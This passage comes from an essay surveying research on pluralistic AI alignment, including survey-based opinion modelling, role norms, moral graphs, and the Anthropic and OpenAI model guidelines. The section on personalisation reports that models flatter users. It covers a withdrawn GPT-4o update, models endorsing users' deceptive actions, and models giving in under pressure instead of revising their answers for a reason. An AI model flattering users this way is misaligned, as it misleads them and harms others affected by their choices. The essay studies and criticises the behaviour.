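*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) generates perspectives for different demographic groups and combines the predictions, without training on opinion data. With four models, its results were 8.4 to 26.4 percent closer to real opinion than those of Modular Pluralism. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned a values survey covering 92 countries into synthetic examples for preference-based training. This gives developers evidence from far more places than they usually have, but people's survey answers about religion don't necessarily show how they want a chatbot to answer them.

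A model's prediction of how a group will answer can be close to the real split and still have a serious omission. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, members of a group split 70, 20 and 10 percent between three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The prediction misplaces only 10 percent of the probability, but it leaves out the answer that one person in ten chose. A prediction of 60, 20 and 20 would be wrong by the same amount and still include all three answers.

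How much weight a group gets also depends on how developers divide people into perspectives. If a system weights three perspectives equally, each gets a third. If developers then split one of them into two denominations, its members' combined share rises to half. Weighting by population avoids this, but gives a small minority very little weight. Wu and Bodhwani think either rule can be right, depending on whether the system is supposed to estimate public opinion or help people deliberate.

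Researchers have made less progress on covering the range of reasonable views, known as Overton pluralism. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2026) scored models on this from 0 to 1, and their averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, of which 29 specified both an aim and a real group of people to measure it against. Some had more than one aim or group, giving 38 combinations, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. None of the Overton studies tested coverage separately for different countries or subgroups. So researchers can now make models' answers more varied and compare them with survey data, but they have much less evidence that a model can explain a minority's position in a way its members would recognise.

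Even if a model presents a range of views well, the product around it may keep that from helping users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that an interface can reduce varied output to a single voice. A hurried reader may mistake three positions for one moderate opinion if they appear in the same paragraph in the same calm tone.

### Role norms, deliberation and shared goods

All these methods start from what people say they prefer or value. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) criticises the common assumption that a system matches people's values if it matches their preferences. For example, a man who values patience may still prefer a chatbot that helps him write an angry email.

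*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning an AI system with norms for its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these norms. Mara and Tomas will never agree about how to spend a winter, but they could easily agree that a travel adviser should be honest about avalanches, keep their plans private and not take commissions from hut owners. The proposal's main strength seems to be that people often need to agree on much less to define a role than to define a good life.

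Its weakness is that people sometimes disagree about the role itself. Lena's colleague might think a good adviser tells a young woman's parents when she plans to leave home. A negotiation could also favour whoever has more power, as in Harman's account of why the duty to help is weak. For systems that act for people instead of only answering them, *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds questions such as which role applies, how to resolve conflicts and when to bring in a human.

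Norms also help only if the system applies them consistently. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine frontier models on three dilemmas. In one, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. The researchers wrote five morally equivalent versions of each dilemma and raised the stakes in five steps. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was coherent across all three dilemmas.

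Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That seems too strong, because they designed the dilemmas so that either choice was defensible, and a system could be inconsistent on those but reliable on clear cases. Still, a customer can hardly rely on a role's norms if the outcome depends on how somebody phrased the instructions.

Another proposal is to interview people about their values. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe a "moral graph". A chatbot asks people what they think matters in a situation, such as advising someone about an abortion, and helps them describe the value behind their answer. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The values become points on the graph, and these judgments become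 arrows between them. A model can then follow the values that many arrows lead to.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 percent thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value didn't come out on top. This is impressive for questions chosen to be divisive. But people can find a procedure fair even if its results are unwise. Calling one value "wiser" than another also assumes that some changes of values are improvements, and a relativist would ask by whose standards. People who have changed their values tend to approve of the change, as Tomas would after a winter in the hut.

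*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a method in which developers use public deliberation to choose the general principles that a model should follow. This resembles the older neutral procedures and has the same problem, which is that somebody has to decide who takes part and what they discuss.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They cite international research that found some patterns in what helps people flourish nearly everywhere, including the importance of social connection, as well as trade-offs that depend on context. A few such goods could serve as a basis, with people deciding the rest for themselves.

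Laukkonen and colleagues see the danger of paternalism and say that users and communities should decide what a system tries to achieve. Some people might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others might choose one that holds them to their long-term goals. They also reject what they call "naïve moral relativism", under which a system would satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate. These commitments are compatible only if somebody can judge which preferences are inappropriate without taking the decision away from the user. If social connection is part of the anchor, for example, an assistant might keep suggesting that Mara join a club.

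*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* objects to pluralistic alignment more fundamentally. Developers could easily train one AI to share a degrowth environmentalist's values and another to share a national-conservative culture warrior's, but the paper argues that they shouldn't, because whether a society thrives depends partly on how good its values are. An objectivist will sympathise, but people have to agree on what counts as thriving before they can judge values by it. Agreement is fairly easy about failed states, where people lack things everyone needs, but harder when the choice is between economic growth and quiet villages.

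### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two of the largest AI companies publish documents about how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise lets its models raise concerns about a user's plan but wants them to respect the user's decision. Under either document, Mara should get help planning her winter, along with a frank warning about going without a radio.

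On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinions. OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant views fairly and to present a particular view when a user asks. In Sorensen's terms, this is roughly Overton pluralism by default, with steering on request. Neither company asks its models to give each opinion as often as the public holds it.

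Both companies set limits on this balance. OpenAI wants its models to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong, and Anthropic warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Both also have rules that no user can change, so the design is similar to a government guaranteeing everyone a minimum and letting people choose beyond that.

Anthropic relies more openly on shared ideas about a good life. Its constitution draws on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life. It treats flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and encouraging genuine connection as caring. Most people would agree, and this approach should protect some lonely users. It could also mislead a model about Mara, because someone who thrives on solitude and someone withdrawing from the world may write very similar messages. Where ethical traditions conflict,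 Anthropic wants Claude to emphasise cooperation and fair terms for living together, which is close to Wong's value of accommodation.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Results like Libert's are a reason to test whether the models actually behave that way.

### When the system adapts to one person

One way to serve people who need different things is to give each of them their own assistant. Mara's would help her choose a stove, and Tomas's would find him a choir. In the PRISM-X experiment, people rated a model trained on their own preferences slightly above one trained on everybody's. But an assistant can also misuse what it learns about a person's preferences.

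A system that adapts to each user's values may flatter people. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of views in real online discussions and found that the answers covered fewer views when the models were given the user's beliefs. People who share the most about themselves may therefore get the narrowest answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too flattering, and said it had focused too much on users' short-term feedback.

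An assistant should sometimes change its answer when a user objects, because the user may be right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) tries to measure whether a model revises its position for a reason or merely gives in. In a small test of two frontier models, both tended to agree with users under pressure without revising their answers well. The paper adds that this can undermine pluralism even in a system whose training represented many views, because each user sees only one conversation. If Mara says she has decided against a radio, an assistant that replies "great choice" fails to tell her what most mountaineers would say.

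A system that adapts to people can also keep treating them according to old preferences. Suppose an assistant estimates Mara's taste for solitude from the average of all her past choices, and 90 of her first 100 choices were solitary. If she then picks solitude only half the time, the estimate will take another 100 choices to fall to 70 percent. If the assistant used just her latest 50 choices, the estimate would fall to 70 percent after 25. In practice it could take longer, because an assistant that predicts that she wants solitude may stop offering her company, leaving her no chance to choose it.

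Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, raises the same concern about whole societies, whose norms change while a trained model stays the same. Freedman proposes building each person's reward model from shared components, so that a few numbers are enough to describe an individual. A jury of these models guides the system, and developers can update the jury without repeating the expensive parts of training. This would let the system keep up with changing values, but it couldn't distinguish a change that people would welcome from one it had caused, and in the second case it would be adapting to its own influence.

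The third risk is harm to other people. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly, but the ratings left out the other person in the conflict, who was also harmed.

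In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can pursue its goals accurately and openly and still be misaligned because it serves some people to the detriment of others. His example is predictive policing, where the communities a system affects most have the least chance to correct it. He concludes that alignment is largely a matter of governance, and that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that.

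To reduce flattery, developers can ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and check that the facts and the range of views stay the same. To reduce lock-in, they can let people see and correct what the system has inferred about them, and give old choices less weight. They can also have the system occasionally offer something that doesn't fit the profile, so that Mara would hear about the choir even if she then turned it down.

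Rules that personal settings can't change are probably the best protection against harm to others. An assistant may learn that Mara prefers short warnings, but it shouldn't help her forge a medical certificate. These rules don't have to come from a majority. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that preserving raters' disagreements in training reduced toxic output about 53 percent more than training on majority votes. A remark that most people find harmless may insult the few it is about, and a majority vote would discard their ratings.

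Developers can check the first two limits more easily than the third. They can ask Mara whether her assistant flatters her or is out of date. To learn whether it harms other people, they would have to find her parents and the rescue team, who may not know that she has an assistant.
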